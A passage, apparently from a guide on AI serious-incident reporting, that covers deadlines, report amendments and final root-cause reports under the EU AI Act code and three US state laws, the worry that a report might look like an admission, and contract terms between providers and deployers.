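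If two labels are plausible, the company should work to the shorter deadline. The laws make this fairly easy. The European code lets a provider state in its first report that it doesn't yet have some required information. The provider must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. All three states let a developer amend its first report.

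Lawyers may worry that an early report will look like an admission of wrongdoing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident isn't one, though it's unclear whether this will hold in practice. Too many precautionary reports could also make the important ones easier to miss. That is a bigger concern under the European code, which covers individual injuries, than in the states, where few events come close to the thresholds.

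Providers and deployers can settle the rest in their contracts. Each should name a contact who can be reached at night, and the deployer should tell the provider within 24 hours if it suspects that the model contributed to serious harm. The provider should tell the deployer within the same time if it finds a flaw that could affect the deployer's product. Neither should wait for the other to agree on the cause before notifying an authority, because 72 hours is too short to resolve who was at fault.
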